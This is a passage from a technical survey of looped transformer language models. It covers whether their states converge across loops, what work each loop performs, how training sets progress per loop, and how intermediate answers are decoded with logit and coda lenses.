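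To test whether strict sharing was limiting the gains, Ekbote and colleagues gave each loop rank-8 adapters and trained them together with the shared weights. They also tried versions in which each loop mixes the adapters of all the loops, and the most flexible version usually worked best. The adapters barely helped with two loops but clearly helped with four or eight, where they added only 1.1–4.3% to the parameters of a 300-million-parameter model. The improvement persisted at 500 million and 1 billion parameters but was generally smaller.

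This pattern suggests that a single block suits every loop less well as the number of loops grows. But each loop has its own adapters, so a model with eight loops has four times as many adapter weights as one with two. Some of the larger gain may come from those extra weights rather than from letting the loops differ. The benefit was largest when the whole stack looped, smaller when only the middle did, and inconsistent when each layer repeated immediately. Layers at the ends of a fully looped stack have to work both next to the input or output and in the middle of the computation, so they may benefit most from separate weights.

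Adapters did not make up for the lack of separate layers. An unshared model with twice as many layers usually had a lower loss for about the same training computation, although it added 51.4% to the parameters in the 300-million-parameter case. The study reports these comparisons as curves, so it does not give the percentage of the gap that the adapters closed.

Strict sharing can also reduce quality because the shared weights are hard to train. *Loop Dropout* examines the common practice of adapting a trained looped model with one low-rank update shared by all loops. Standard training produced an update that acted mainly in the late loops. Randomly switching the update off in some loops during training, and scaling it up in the others to compensate, strengthened its effect in the early loops and improved results. The adapted model still used identical weights in every loop, so better training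 achieved part of what separate adapters for each loop are meant to provide.

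## Whether looped models settle as they iterate

If a looped model refines an estimate, each loop should change the state less than the one before, and running more loops than in training should not hurt performance. Several groups have tested both predictions on trained models, and the results depend on the model's design.

### Fixed points, contractions and spectral radius

The simplest loop with input injection has a single number as its state:

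h_(t+1) = ρh_t + e

A fixed point is a state that another loop leaves unchanged. It satisfies h = ρh + e, so it equals e/(1 − ρ) unless ρ is 1. If h starts at 0 and e = 1, a ρ of 0.5 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2, and each loop halves the remaining distance. With ρ = 1, the state instead goes 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit. The update with ρ = 0.5 is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two states by at least some constant factor. Repeating a contraction leads to the same fixed point from any start.

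When the state is a vector, a matrix A takes the place of ρ. If A's spectral radius (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) is below 1, the loop converges to the same fixed point from every start, but it need not be a contraction. For example, the matrix [[0.5, 4], [0, 0.5]] has a spectral radius of 0.5, yet it turns (0, 1) into (4, 0.5). Four more applications give first coordinates of 4, 3, 2 and 1.25, so the difference between two states can grow at first and still shrink to zero. A transformer block is nonlinear, so near a fixed point the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of the loop's output with respect to its input) takes the place of A.

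Some common measures of convergence can mislead. When ρ = 1, every loop adds 1, but the change relative to the current state is 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which falls below 2% after 50 loops. Cosine similarity can mislead even more, because it ignores length. Suppose the state starts at (0, 1) and every loop adds (1, 0). After 10 loops it is (10, 1), and after 128 it is (128, 1). The cosine similarity between these two states is 0.996, although they are 118 apart and the state still moves by 1 every loop.

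### A settled loop still moves

Blayney and colleagues ran four looped models on 256 GSM8K problems and measured the distance between each layer's state at every loop and the same layer's state after 128 loops. The distance fell quickly in Huginn, Retrofitted Llama and Parcae, but Ouro's states kept drifting. The distance has to reach zero at loop 128, where each state is compared with itself, so the evidence for settling is how early the distance falls.

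The changes between Ouro's successive loops also became small, but that does not guarantee that its state settles. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on shrink towards zero, yet their sum grows without bound. Ouro normalises its state after every loop, so the state can keep drifting without growing.

Huang and colleagues point to a practical sign of the same split. Normally, each token produces new keys and values in every loop, and attention reads these vectors when processing later tokens. If the states have settled, the model should work about as well when later tokens can use only the keys and values from the final loop. This restriction barely changes Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K, but Ouro's accuracy collapses at four loops.

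Even after a loop has settled, the state can change from layer to layer within it. Suppose layer 1 halves the state and layer 2 adds 1. A full loop computes h/2 + 1, which has a fixed point at 2. From there, layer 1 takes the state to 1 and layer 2 takes it back to 2. Blayney and colleagues prove more generally that if a complete loop leaves the state unchanged, the state after each layer is also the same on every loop. The model therefore cycles through a set of fixed points, one for each layer.

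Convergence in a ResNet requires the updates of successive blocks to shrink, but a looped model can settle while its individual layers keep making large updates, as long as each full loop produces no net change.

If the state settles as the model loops, attention must settle too. A layer computes its attention scores by multiplying states together through its query and key weights. If the states are bounded, a small change in them changes the scores at most proportionally, and after the softmax, the attention weights change by at most half as much as the scores. The difference between a layer's attention patterns in two successive loops is therefore at most a constant times the difference between its inputs in those loops. This argument depends on shared weights, because two layers with different weights can attend differently even to identical states.

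Over eight loops, each layer's attention pattern was most similar to its own pattern in other loops. This was true even of Ouro, so stable attention over a few loops does not show that the state has reached a fixed point.

### What makes a loop stable

To separate the effects of architecture from those of training, Blayney and colleagues also tested 12-layer loops with random weights. They used the normalisation schemes of Huginn, Ouro and the retrofitted models, each with and without input injection. No scheme was stable without injection. With injection, most reached fixed points, but Ouro's remained unstable.

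Cosine similarity made one of the unstable versions look settled. This version normalised only the inputs to attention and MLP layers and had no injection, so its residual stream kept growing until each new contribution was tiny by comparison, as in the (128, 1) example.

Part of the benefit of injection comes from A, the matrix that multiplies the old state in Prairie and colleagues' equation, h_(t+1) = A h_t + B e + R(h_t, e). Without injection, A is the identity, which has a spectral radius of 1. Blayney and colleagues show that if an adapter's weights are initialised independently at random with a standard deviation below 1/√D, where D is the width of the stream, the spectral radius of A is almost certainly below 1 in a wide model. The common Xavier initialisation meets this condition.

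Training did not undo this in the retrofitted models. A had a spectral radius of 0.48 in Retrofitted Llama, 0.45 in the TinyLlama version and 0.52 in a version of OLMo-2. Huginn's value was 0.24, but Huginn normalises the stream itself, so the equation does not describe it properly.

These values leave out R, the contribution of the attention and MLP layers, whose derivatives also affect stability. If those layers take normalised inputs, their outputs are bounded. If Be + R has maximum length c, and A multiplies the state by a number ρ between 0 and 1, then the state's length cannot stay above c/(1 − ρ) in the long run. This rules out unlimited growth, but the state could still cycle within that limit without settling.

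For a more controlled test, Blayney and colleagues trained 140-million-parameter versions of Parcae in which a single fixed number ρ, set to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, replaced A. The number of loops in training varied around a mean of 8 and never exceeded 16. They then ran the models for up to 128 loops. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing, and perplexity rose once the number of loops passed the trained range. With smaller values, the length of the state and the perplexity stayed steady. With ρ = 0.25, the layers also kept the roles they had at loop 16.

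The model with ρ = 1 still received the input in every loop, so injection is not enough if the old state passes through at full strength.

### Orbits, drifts and slow tokens

Geiping and colleagues found that not every token in Huginn settles. Some tokens' states orbit, and others, which they call sliders, drift steadily in one direction. Blayney and colleagues counted these cases across the GSM8K test questions. They classed a token as settled if its state had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with its final state in at least 90% of the loops.

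Without a system prompt, 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to settle. Geiping and colleagues made their orbit plots with a long system prompt that gives the model a thoughtful persona. With that prompt, the share rose to 0.14%, and 2.8% of questions contained at least one token that failed to settle. Retrofitted Llama had almost no such tokens.

The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting trajectories and warn that the exact percentages depend on them. The rule is also lenient. A cosine of 0.95 is an angle of about 18 degrees, so a state could keep circling within that angle and still count as settled.

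In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) studied models with several separate looped blocks, each of which has one or two layers, according to Blayney and colleagues. The state of such a model changes on two scales, between loops of the same block and from one block to the next. It can settle within one block and move again when the next begins, so results from single-loop models do not directly apply.

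Even tokens that settle do so at different times. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (Logan, 2026) measured this in a small language model trained with a random number of loops, averaging about eight. The average KL divergence between each token's predictions after successive loops fell from 0.39 at loop 2 to 0.00054 at loop 8 and 0.0000085 at loop 16, and the changes in the state shrank too.

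Half of the tokens had settled by about loop 6, but 33% were still changing at loop 7 and 10% at loop 8. Whitespace settled earliest and content words latest. Stopping each token once its prediction stabilised gave the same loss as eight loops for every token, with an average of only 4.94. A linear classifier that tried to predict from a single state when to stop needed almost all eight. (These are savings on paper, because Logan's test code still ran every loop.)

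In Huginn, Huang and colleagues counted a token as settled once its relative change stayed below 2%. Later tokens sometimes settled before earlier ones, and a token's position was only weakly correlated with when it settled (rank correlation 0.14). The tokens that settle early probably depend little on earlier tokens that are still changing.

### Pushing the state off course

A more direct test of contraction is to disturb the state and see whether the disturbance fades. In *Beyond Depth Truncation*, Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026) paused partway through the computation to add random noise a tenth as long as the state, then tracked the noise's size through the remaining steps. A step is a loop in Huginn, a layer in the standard models and one run of a shared block in Sona, a looped model with 543 million parameters. A factor below 1 means the noise shrinks.

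| Model | Type | Factor per step |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | looped | 0.892 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | standard | 1.011 |
| Sona, 1,000 more training steps at random depth | looped | 1.053 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | standard | 1.060 |
| Sona | looped | 1.067 |
| Sona, 1,000 more training steps at fixed depth | looped | 1.069 |

At Huginn's rate, 32 loops would reduce the noise to about 2.6% of its original size. Huginn's updates also shrank, from 92% of the state's length to 1.9%, whereas Sona's did not shrink steadily over its eight block runs.

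Sona is the only other looped model in the comparison and had completed just 40,000 of its 110,000 planned training steps, so the test does not show that looped models generally expand. Part of the increase in the standard models may come from growth of the whole residual stream, because the test does not divide the noise by the current length of the state.

Huginn's status is also disputed. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, place it among the models that do not settle. They classify models by their largest Lyapunov exponent, the average logarithmic growth rate of a small disturbance in the direction where it grows fastest. They count a model as settling if this exponent is below −0.05.

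The logarithm of 0.892 is −0.114, which would pass that threshold. But Dau and colleagues used random noise, which spreads over all directions. Suppose the state has 5,000 directions, and noise shrinks by a factor of 0.89 per loop in all but one, where it does not shrink. Over 32 loops, the total noise would shrink by an average factor of about 0.89 per loop. The random-noise test would therefore show strong contraction even though the largest exponent was zero. Both groups may be right about Huginn, although differences between their test inputs could also explain the disagreement.

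### Whether oscillation does useful work

An orbit could be part of a calculation or leftover motion after it has finished. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, report that earlier work found orbits and drifts particularly on tokens that require extended computation. That is only a correlation, so they changed the oscillation directly in two small puzzle solvers, FPRM (7 million parameters) and HRM (27 million).

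They first show how one slow oscillation can hold back everything else. Suppose one part of the state, u, flips sign and shrinks by 5% each loop, and feeds into another part, v:

u_(t+1) = −0.95u_t

v_(t+1) = 0.5v_t + u_t

On its own, v would shrink by a factor of 100 in seven loops, but because u drives it, v eventually shrinks at u's rate and takes about 90 loops.

In the trained models, Park and Rusch waited until the state was near a correct solution, then used the Jacobian to find the slow oscillation, which flips back and forth in FPRM and spirals in HRM. They removed only this oscillation from the state, once, and let the model continue normally. The state settled sooner, by about as much as the Jacobian predicted, and FPRM's decoded answer stayed the same, so the oscillation was only delaying convergence at that stage.

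Repeatedly suppressing FPRM's alternating motion before its answer had stabilised reduced accuracy. So the same kind of motion can help the model find an answer and then delay settling. This evidence comes from small puzzle-solving models, and nobody has shown that Huginn's orbits work the same way.

Park and Rusch then designed a model, QRR, whose readout ignores certain rotations of the state. The state can keep rotating after everything that affects the answer has settled. QRR stops when only this rotation remains. On hard Sudoku puzzles, this took a median of 27 steps, compared with 122 for FPRM. When QRR stopped, its answer was correct 99.9% of the time, compared with 91.1% for FPRM. FPRM stops when its state has almost stopped changing, so its errors show that a state can look settled and still give the wrong answer.

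### Whether extra loops are safe

According to *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, more loops cannot change an answer if the total length of the state's remaining steps is smaller than its distance to the nearest state that decodes to a different answer. For example, if the next step has length 0.1 and every later step is half as long as the one before, the state can move at most 0.2 further. If the remaining steps have no finite total length, the answer could stay the same for a thousand loops and then change.

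Viakhirev and colleagues tested whether training can produce this kind of safety. They trained small models with 16 loops on Sudoku, using 800 puzzles at each of three difficulty levels, and added a penalty on the length of the last update. On harder puzzles than any in training, accuracy rose from 19% at 16 loops to 34% with more loops. Without the penalty, the models drifted and accuracy was 3%. Adding the penalty to a different looped design also stopped extra loops from lowering accuracy on addition problems with long carries.

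Settling alone was not enough to solve the harder puzzles. A version of the Sudoku model without the connections that pass information along rows, columns and boxes contracted more strongly than any other version but solved none of them. The group also trained Huginn with a related objective that doesn't require correct answers. This raised its accuracy from 0% to 100% on a digit-copying test of whether extra loops are safe, but Huginn still could not use extra loops to solve harder problems.

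Models can also learn to tolerate extra loops without an explicit training penalty. Huang and colleagues trained models with exactly five loops, then ran them for 64. Perplexity rose by more than 25% in models trained by backpropagating through all five loops, but by at most 2% in those trained by backpropagating through only the last two. One possible reason is that full backpropagation can fit the five loops to one another so that the state is right only at loop 5, while backpropagating through only the last two trains them to improve whatever state they receive.

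Varying the number of loops in training has a similar effect. Logan compared random and fixed depth in a model trained on simple children's stories. The table shows those results, Huang and colleagues' test, and a result for Ouro from *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models* (Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Loops in training | Measure | Near the trained depth | With more loops |
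|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-2.6B | 4 | accuracy, true-or-false logic circuits | 64.2% | 58.3% at 32 loops |
| Story model, fixed depth | 4 | loss | 1.97 | 2.50 at 16 loops |
| Story model, random depth | around 4 | loss | 1.886 | 1.883 at 16 loops |
| Logan's larger model, random depth | around 8 | loss | 3.202 | 3.203 at 32 loops |
| Huang and colleagues, full backpropagation | 5 | perplexity | baseline | over 25% higher at 64 loops |
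| Huang and colleagues, last two loops only | 5 | perplexity | baseline | at most 2% higher at 64 loops |

The models trained at random depth remained stable but barely improved with loops beyond the training average. Logan attributes this to the computation having already finished. Training at random depth can also worsen predictions. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, models trained only at five loops predicted better at that depth than models trained with Huginn's broad spread of loop counts. Logan found no such drawback in the story model.

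A looped model can tolerate different loop counts without settling. After Sona's 1,000 extra steps of training at random depth, the loss after one block run was only 0.12 nats higher than after eight, compared with 1.40 before. Yet noise still grew by a factor of 1.053 with each block run. The final layers had apparently learned to read states from many depths. The extra training also raised the loss after eight runs from 1.44 to 1.58.

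A state of limited size also doesn't guarantee that more loops will work. *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation* removed the normalisation between Ouro's loops and left its final readout unchanged. The state never grew beyond about twice its length at loop 1, but Ouro-2.6B's accuracy on the logic circuits fell to 5.8% at three loops and zero at four. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was no longer choosing either of the two allowed answers.

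On two synthetic tasks, across 16 random seeds per version, models with 19 million parameters trained without this normalisation did better beyond their trained depth than models trained with it. Ouro therefore depends on the normalisation because training fitted its weights to normalised states, not because every looped model needs it.

### Which kind of refinement each model shows

The evidence for convergence is strongest for Huginn, at least for most tokens and most directions of its state. Dau and colleagues report that its loss falls by 1.83 nats between 1 and 32 loops, with almost all of the drop by loop 16. This supports loss descent across the loops as a whole, but less strongly than Jastrzębski and colleagues' gradient measurements support it in ResNets.

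Retrofitted Llama and Parcae also converge. McLeish and colleagues found that the retrofitted TinyLlama improved with more loops, which suggests that looping lowers the loss in that family of models, but not that every loop does. Logan's larger model also converges, and its loss falls from 3.80 after one loop to 3.20 after eight.

Ouro does not converge to a fixed point. Its accuracy on the logic circuits rises from 53.0% after one loop to 64.2% after four and then declines, so it improves its answers within the trained range but then overshoots, as Lippl and colleagues' ResNets did.

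None of this shows that every loop estimates the same quantity. A model could work out (2 + 3) × 4 in two loops, one operation in each, and then keep the answer unchanged in every later loop. Its state would converge and its loss would fall, even though the first two loops calculated different things. To rule that out, researchers have to examine what the layers do in each loop and what the intermediate states contain.

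## Whether every loop does the same work

Two loops with the same weights can still do different work, because each starts from a different state. "The same" can mean three things here:

- Same weights: every loop uses the same parameters, which is true by design.
- Same broad role: a layer does the same kind of job in every loop, such as gathering information from other tokens or sharpening a prediction.
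- Same operation: every loop takes the same step on the problem, such as following one link in a chain.

A layer can keep the same role in every loop while the operation it performs changes. For example, a layer might look up a relevant fact in every loop but retrieve new information only in the first three. Research on looped language models has mostly measured roles, and the evidence on operations comes mainly from small models trained on puzzles.

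### The mixing score

Blayney and colleagues looked inside each loop for the stages of inference found in standard transformers. Their main measure is the mixing score, which describes how widely a layer spreads its attention. Suppose the token at position i gives attention weights α_1 to α_i to the tokens up to and including itself. The entropy of those weights is

H_i = −(α_1 log α_1 + α_2 log α_2 + … + α_i log α_i)

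H_i reaches its maximum, log i, when all the attention weights are equal. The mixing score is the average of H_i / log i over a layer's attention heads, 256 GSM8K problems, and all positions except the first, where the token can attend only to itself.

At position 4, weights of (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) contribute 1 to the average, (½, ½, 0, 0) contribute 0.5, and (1, 0, 0, 0) contribute 0. Weights of (0, 0, 0, 1) also contribute 0, although the token then attends to itself instead of to the first token. Two layers with equal scores therefore spread their attention equally widely but may attend to different tokens.

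### Stages that repeat within each loop

Blayney and colleagues found that the mixing scores went through a similar cycle in every loop, so the stages repeat within each loop instead of spreading across the loops. They compared each loop's scores, layer by layer, with a standard model's. For models with a prelude and coda, they included those layers at either end of the loop.

| Model | Standard model for comparison | Average correlation | Layers in the comparison that never loop |
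|---|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted Llama | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.89 | 8 of 14 |
| Parcae 770M | Parcae of the same size, trained with one loop | 0.81 | 12 of 18 |
| Ouro 1.4B | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.47 | 0 of 24 |
| Huginn-0125 | Llama 3.2 1B | −0.24 | 4 of 8 |

Retrofitted Llama kept the stages of the model it came from. Its prelude carries out the early stages, the shared block repeats the middle ones, and the coda carries out the late ones. Parcae's stages differ from those of older language models but match those of its single-loop control.

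The two highest correlations are partly due to layers that run only once, because these layers contribute the same scores to every comparison. Ouro has no such layers, so it is a harder test. Its correlation was 0.64 in the first loop, so the other three loops averaged only about 0.41. Each loop of Ouro therefore repeats a Llama-like sequence, but only loosely. In Ouro 2.6B, each half of the block follows the sequence separately, probably because the developers made the model by duplicating the smaller one's layers. Its four loops therefore go through the sequence about eight times.

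The way Ouro and Parcae were trained may have encouraged this repetition. Ouro is trained to predict the next token after every loop, and Parcae is sometimes trained with a single loop, like a standard model. To remove both influences, Blayney and colleagues trained small models with exactly four loops and a loss on the final state only. Similar stages still appeared within each loop, most clearly in models with a prelude and coda but no input injection. With injection, the last loop resembled a standard model more closely, and the earlier loops less closely.

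Huginn's layers also keep steady roles from loop to loop, but the sequence of roles matches no standard model that the researchers examined. They attribute the mismatch to Huginn's normalisation of the residual stream after every attention and MLP step, which prevents the massive activations behind attention sinks. When they removed the output of the MLP that creates these activations in Retrofitted Llama, its stages stopped resembling those of a standard model. Retrofitted Llama therefore needs massive activations for its usual stages, but testing the explanation for Huginn directly would require training a version without the extra normalisation.

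### The same roles with different results

Deep supervision makes Ouro's state decodable as a next-token prediction at the end of every loop, so the next loop's early layers have to move it back out of that format before the middle layers can work on it. When Blayney and colleagues applied the logit lens to Ouro on science questions, accuracy in the later loops fell during the first layers and rose again towards the end. The first loop doesn't need this step because it starts from token embeddings. Models with a coda can leave the conversion into next-token format to layers that run once.

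In Huginn, the layers keep similar roles from loop to loop, but later loops add less information that a linear probe can detect. Probe accuracy on the same science questions rose sharply over about the first ten loops and then levelled off, so loop 20 adds much less than loop 5 even though both use the same weights. The entropy of the decoded predictions did not fall meaningfully from one loop to the next in any of the four models, so the stages do not spread the sharpening of predictions across loops either.

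Individual attention heads could also change function between loops, as researchers have found in looped vision transformers. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) tests this in the last layer of the shared block. It measures how far a fingerprint of each head's attention moves across loops and divides that by the distance between the fingerprints of two different heads. A ratio near 0 means the head keeps its function, and a ratio near 1 means its attention changes as much across loops as it differs from another head's.

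The ratios ranged from 0.02 in Rec-OLMo to 0.44 in Ouro-1.4B. Roughly half of Ouro's movement was a drift common to all heads, and removing it lowered the ratio to 0.24. The remaining movement was nearly the same on every prompt, with correlations of 0.95–0.98, so it depends on the loop and hardly at all on the prompt. Ouro's heads therefore make a fixed adjustment in each loop without swapping roles. Ekbote and colleagues' per-loop adapters helped most in models with four or more loops, and they may improve results by making similar adjustments easier.

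### Why settled loops look alike

Loops can be similar because the model has converged. Once it reaches a fixed point, every later loop repeats the same computation, so skipping one changes nothing. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* that skipping these later loops therefore cannot show what the model did before it settled. The same is true of comparing the loops' Jacobians.

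One experiment used 64 small looped models that had all learned their tasks perfectly at the trained lengths. On longer inputs, their accuracy ranged from 0 to 100%. In all 50 models that had solved enough examples to test, skipping a single loop never changed a correct answer, so the test did not distinguish models that had learned a general method from models that had not.

This weakens part of the evidence for repeated stages. Retrofitted Llama and Parcae settle quickly, so their later loops would look alike whatever the earlier ones did. The first few loops are more informative, as is Ouro, whose state never settles. (When Ouro runs for more loops than in training, its stages drift too.)

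### How training sets the progress per loop

Zhang and colleagues studied what happens before a model settles, using tasks with a known correct output at every position. In the main task, each input token represents a reordering of a few objects, and at every position the model has to give the combined effect of all the reorderings so far. The researchers recorded the first loop at which each position's answer reached its final value and stayed there.

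The models that learned the main task solved the positions from left to right, a fixed number per loop. This number, the model's speed, depended on how many loops the model had in training. The table gives median speeds for small models that reordered four objects.

| Loops in training for n positions | Speed needed to finish | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 positions per loop | 0.51 |
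| n | 1 | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 |

The models learned to work just fast enough to finish within the number of loops used in training. Their speed in positions per loop was v ≈ n/T, where n is the training length and T is the number of training loops. One group of models sped up from 1 position per loop to 2.4 when training continued with fewer loops, and another slowed from 2.4 to 1.2 when training continued with more.

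The rule has limits. On a simpler task, tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, the speed never fell below about 1 to 1.5, no matter how many loops were available. On a harder version of the reordering task, models that needed a speed of 4 reached only about 2.5. Zhang and colleagues present the rule as a regularity. They do not claim that training always favors the slowest solution, because they did not show that faster ones were equally easy to learn.

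To check that the left-to-right progress was not an effect of decoding, they also replaced the state at one position partway through the computation and let the model continue. The resulting errors spread only to later positions that the model had not yet solved.

This explains why extra loops can raise accuracy at first and then lower it. One group of models was trained with about eight loops on sequences of 32 positions, but worked too slowly to finish in eight. Their accuracy rose from 69% at eight loops to 97% at 16, then fell to 78% at 48.

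Each loop in these models performs a similar operation on new positions, so the loops compute different quantities instead of refining one estimate. Weight sharing itself may favour this approach. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which standard transformers solved tasks of this kind by combining neighbouring items in parallel. The weight-sharing models instead worked from left to right, even when they had the position information a parallel method would need.

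### One block that moves one node, two nodes or none

*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) shows that progress can also vary between the loops of a single model, using a graph-walk task. The input lists ten nodes, each with one link to another node, and names a starting node. The model has to name the node reached after following eight links. Wu and colleagues trained small models that ran a two-layer block eight or six times, applying the loss only to the final answer, and then decoded the state after every loop.

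In five of the twelve eight-loop models, the most common prediction advanced one node per loop. In two others, it advanced two nodes in each of loops 2–5 and then stayed on the answer. In another, it advanced 1, 2, 2, 1 and 1 nodes in loops 2–6 and then stopped. So the same weights can move the prediction one node, two nodes or none in different loops.

The decoded prediction does not reliably show what the model has computed, because training never required the intermediate states to be readable. One model's prediction hardly moved in the earlier loops, then jumped seven nodes in a single loop. The model could have been joining links into longer jumps during those earlier loops, in a form that the output layer could not decode. A loop may therefore have done useful work even if the prediction did not move.

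### Choosing the move by changing the state

For a more direct test, Wu and colleagues froze a six-loop model and changed only the state entering one additional loop. If F is the shared block and h_6 the state after six loops, the extra loop computes

h_7 = F(J(h_6))

J is a learned linear map with a constant term. It acts on each token separately, so only the frozen block can look up a link listed elsewhere in the input.

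The researchers trained one version of the map J to make the extra loop advance one node beyond the eight-link answer, and another to make it advance two. On graphs that neither the model nor the maps had seen, the one-node map succeeded 99.6% of the time and the two-node map 98.2%. Without a map, the extra loop advanced one node 48.2% of the time. The model's weights and the number of loops were the same in all three conditions, so the differences came from the state entering the extra loop.

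Control faded when the researchers reused a map. The one-node map's accuracy fell from 99.6% after one extra loop to 93.6% after two, 57.9% after three and 20.5% after four. By the eighth, it was about 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten nodes. Each map was trained on the state after loop 6, and later steered loops produced different states. Wu and colleagues also trained maps for repeated use, which were reliable over the range of loops used in training but much less so beyond it. On one set of eight-node graphs, accuracy averaged 97.4% over loops 9–16, which were within that range, and 35.1% over loops 17–32. Without a map, it averaged 12.5% in both ranges.

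Models also varied in how well their maps could be reused. For five six-loop models, the next table compares each model's own moves with its accuracy when the same map was applied twice in a row. Wu and colleagues count moves around the ten-node cycle, so a move of 8 could also be a move of 2 backwards.

| Model (seed) | Moves in loops 2–6 without steering | One-node map, used twice | Two-node map, used twice |
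|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 93.6% | 68.0% |
| 4 | 2, 8, 0, 7, 1 | 83.2% | 28.8% |
| 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 22.8% | 97.8% |
| 5 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 17.7% | 84.6% |
| 7 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 19.8% | 91.7% |

The three models that move two nodes at a time on their own respond well to repeated two-node steering and badly to repeated one-node steering. This suggests that J mostly selects operations the block has already learned.

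A controlled experiment supports that reading. Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of eight-loop models from identical starting weights and on the same data. One model in each pair learned only from the final answer, while the other also learned to predict the correct node after every loop. They then ran one extra loop, with and without maps.

| Training | Extra loop without a map | One-node map | Two-node map |
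|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | stays on the answer | 66.5% | 50.5% |
| Correct node after every loop | advances one node | 100% | 13.2% |

Training on single steps made one-node moves easy to select and two-node moves hard. The low scores show the limits of this kind of map, since a more flexible change to the state might still produce the missing moves.

### How the state redirects attention

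An attention head's output depends on its attention pattern, which determines how much weight each position gets, and on its values, which are the content taken from those positions. Wu and colleagues used activation patching to separate their effects.

A small case shows how the test works. Two prompts each list who passes a letter to whom. In the first, Carol has the letter and passes it to David. In the second, Alice has the letter and passes it to Bob, while another sentence says that Carol would pass it to Emma. The sentences about Carol occupy the same token positions in both prompts. The researcher runs the second prompt and copies in one part of a head's activity from the first:

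| Copied from the first prompt | What the head contributes | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | the name in Alice's sentence | Bob |
| attention pattern | the name in Carol's sentence in the second prompt | Emma |
| head output | the name it read in the first prompt | David |

"Emma" is the informative answer because neither prompt produces it without patching. It appears only if the head attends to the same position as in the first prompt but reads the second prompt's content there.

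The researchers chose three graph models because their predictions moved by both one and two nodes. In these models, copying the pattern gave the equivalent of Emma in 77.8% of cases, and copying the output gave the equivalent of David in 80.9%. They also tested Ouro-2.6B on a written letter-passing task, where the figures were 71.1% and 93.8%.

The same method measures how much of J's effect passes through attention. In the graph models, copying second-layer attention patterns from a two-node run into a one-node run raised the share of two-node answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. The reverse swap raised the share of one-node answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. Attention patterns therefore determine much of the choice between moves, but other parts of the state also affect it.

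The effect was stronger in Ouro. Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned it to answer questions about one to four passes of the letter. They then froze it and used questions about one to eight passes to train a map that is applied before loops 2, 3 and 4. On 256 eight-pass questions, Ouro answered none correctly without the map and 251 with it. It answered 248 correctly when they copied only the attention patterns of 16 heads in the fourth loop from the run with the map into the run without it. It answered none correctly when they copied values instead, or when the patterns came from another loop, other heads or an unrelated set of passes.

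But an attention pattern from the fourth loop already points to the sentence that contains the answer, so copying it also transfers the result of the steered run's search in earlier loops. The 248 correct answers show that attention controls the final lookup, but not how the earlier loops found the right person.

### From puzzles to language models

The operation that a loop performs therefore depends on the weights and the entering state together. The weights determine what the block can do, and the state helps to select what it does next. An experiment with Qwen3-8B shows that both are needed. Wu and colleagues looped its whole stack of 36 layers and trained it on five kinds of numerical and calendar problem, such as doubling a number several times. They then froze the model and trained a map to extend it from at most four steps to eight. After four steered loops, they continued in four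 different ways on problems that needed five to eight steps:

| After the fourth loop | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| four more loops, with the map before each | 89.7% |
| four more loops, without the map | 28.6% |
| the map four times, without the block | 31.3% |
| stop and answer | 25.6% |

This is a real language model, but its training prepared it for these particular problems. The Ouro results also come after fine-tuning on the test task, so neither experiment shows that a looped language model selects operations this way when processing ordinary text. An external map can redirect a block even if the model's own states rarely do so. The nearest evidence from pretrained models is the head-fingerprint study, in which Ouro's heads changed from loop to loop, but in almost the same way on every prompt. That looks more like a fixed schedule than a choice based on the problem. The fingerprints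 might not reveal such a choice, though, if a head always reads whichever sentence is currently relevant, and that sentence changes.

Puzzles also have a correct next step that researchers can check. In ordinary text, one loop may identify a name at one position, resolve a pronoun at another and prepare a prediction at a third, so there may be no single rate of progress to measure. Zhang and colleagues tested models of up to about 25 million parameters and did not test Huginn or Ouro. They note that applying their measure to such models would first require separating the computation's progress from the effects of tokenisation and answer format.

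## Decoding intermediate answers from looped models

Arithmetic problems have known intermediate results, so researchers can look for these in the loops of a pretrained language model. If a model solved 2 × 3 + 1 one step per loop, it would compute 6 and then 7, and 6 should become readable in an earlier loop than 7. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports little sign of this order in Huginn.

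### The logit lens and the coda lens

Lu and colleagues tested Huginn on 2,000 arithmetic questions that combine three one-digit numbers, such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?" They prompted it to return only the final answer and included four solved examples that showed no working. With 16 loops, Huginn answered 19% of the questions correctly.

The logit lens skips Huginn's two-layer coda, so the researchers also used a coda lens, which runs an intermediate state through the coda before decoding it. With C for the coda, N for the normalisation and W for the output matrix, the two lenses compute

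logit lens: W N(h)

coda lens: W N(C(N(h)))

Applying the coda lens after the fourth and last shared layer shows what Huginn would predict if it stopped at that loop. The lens can also be applied after any of the first three shared layers, but the coda never received states from those layers in training.

For 100 questions, the researchers tracked the average rank of the token that Huginn finally predicted, where rank 1 is the most likely token. In standard transformers this rank usually improves fairly smoothly with depth, but in Huginn it swung widely within every loop. With the logit lens, the token usually ranked well after the first three shared layers and badly after the fourth, whereas it ranked best after the fourth with the coda lens.

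The highest-ranked tokens changed in the same way. The table shows the top five for one question at loop 16.

| State after | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
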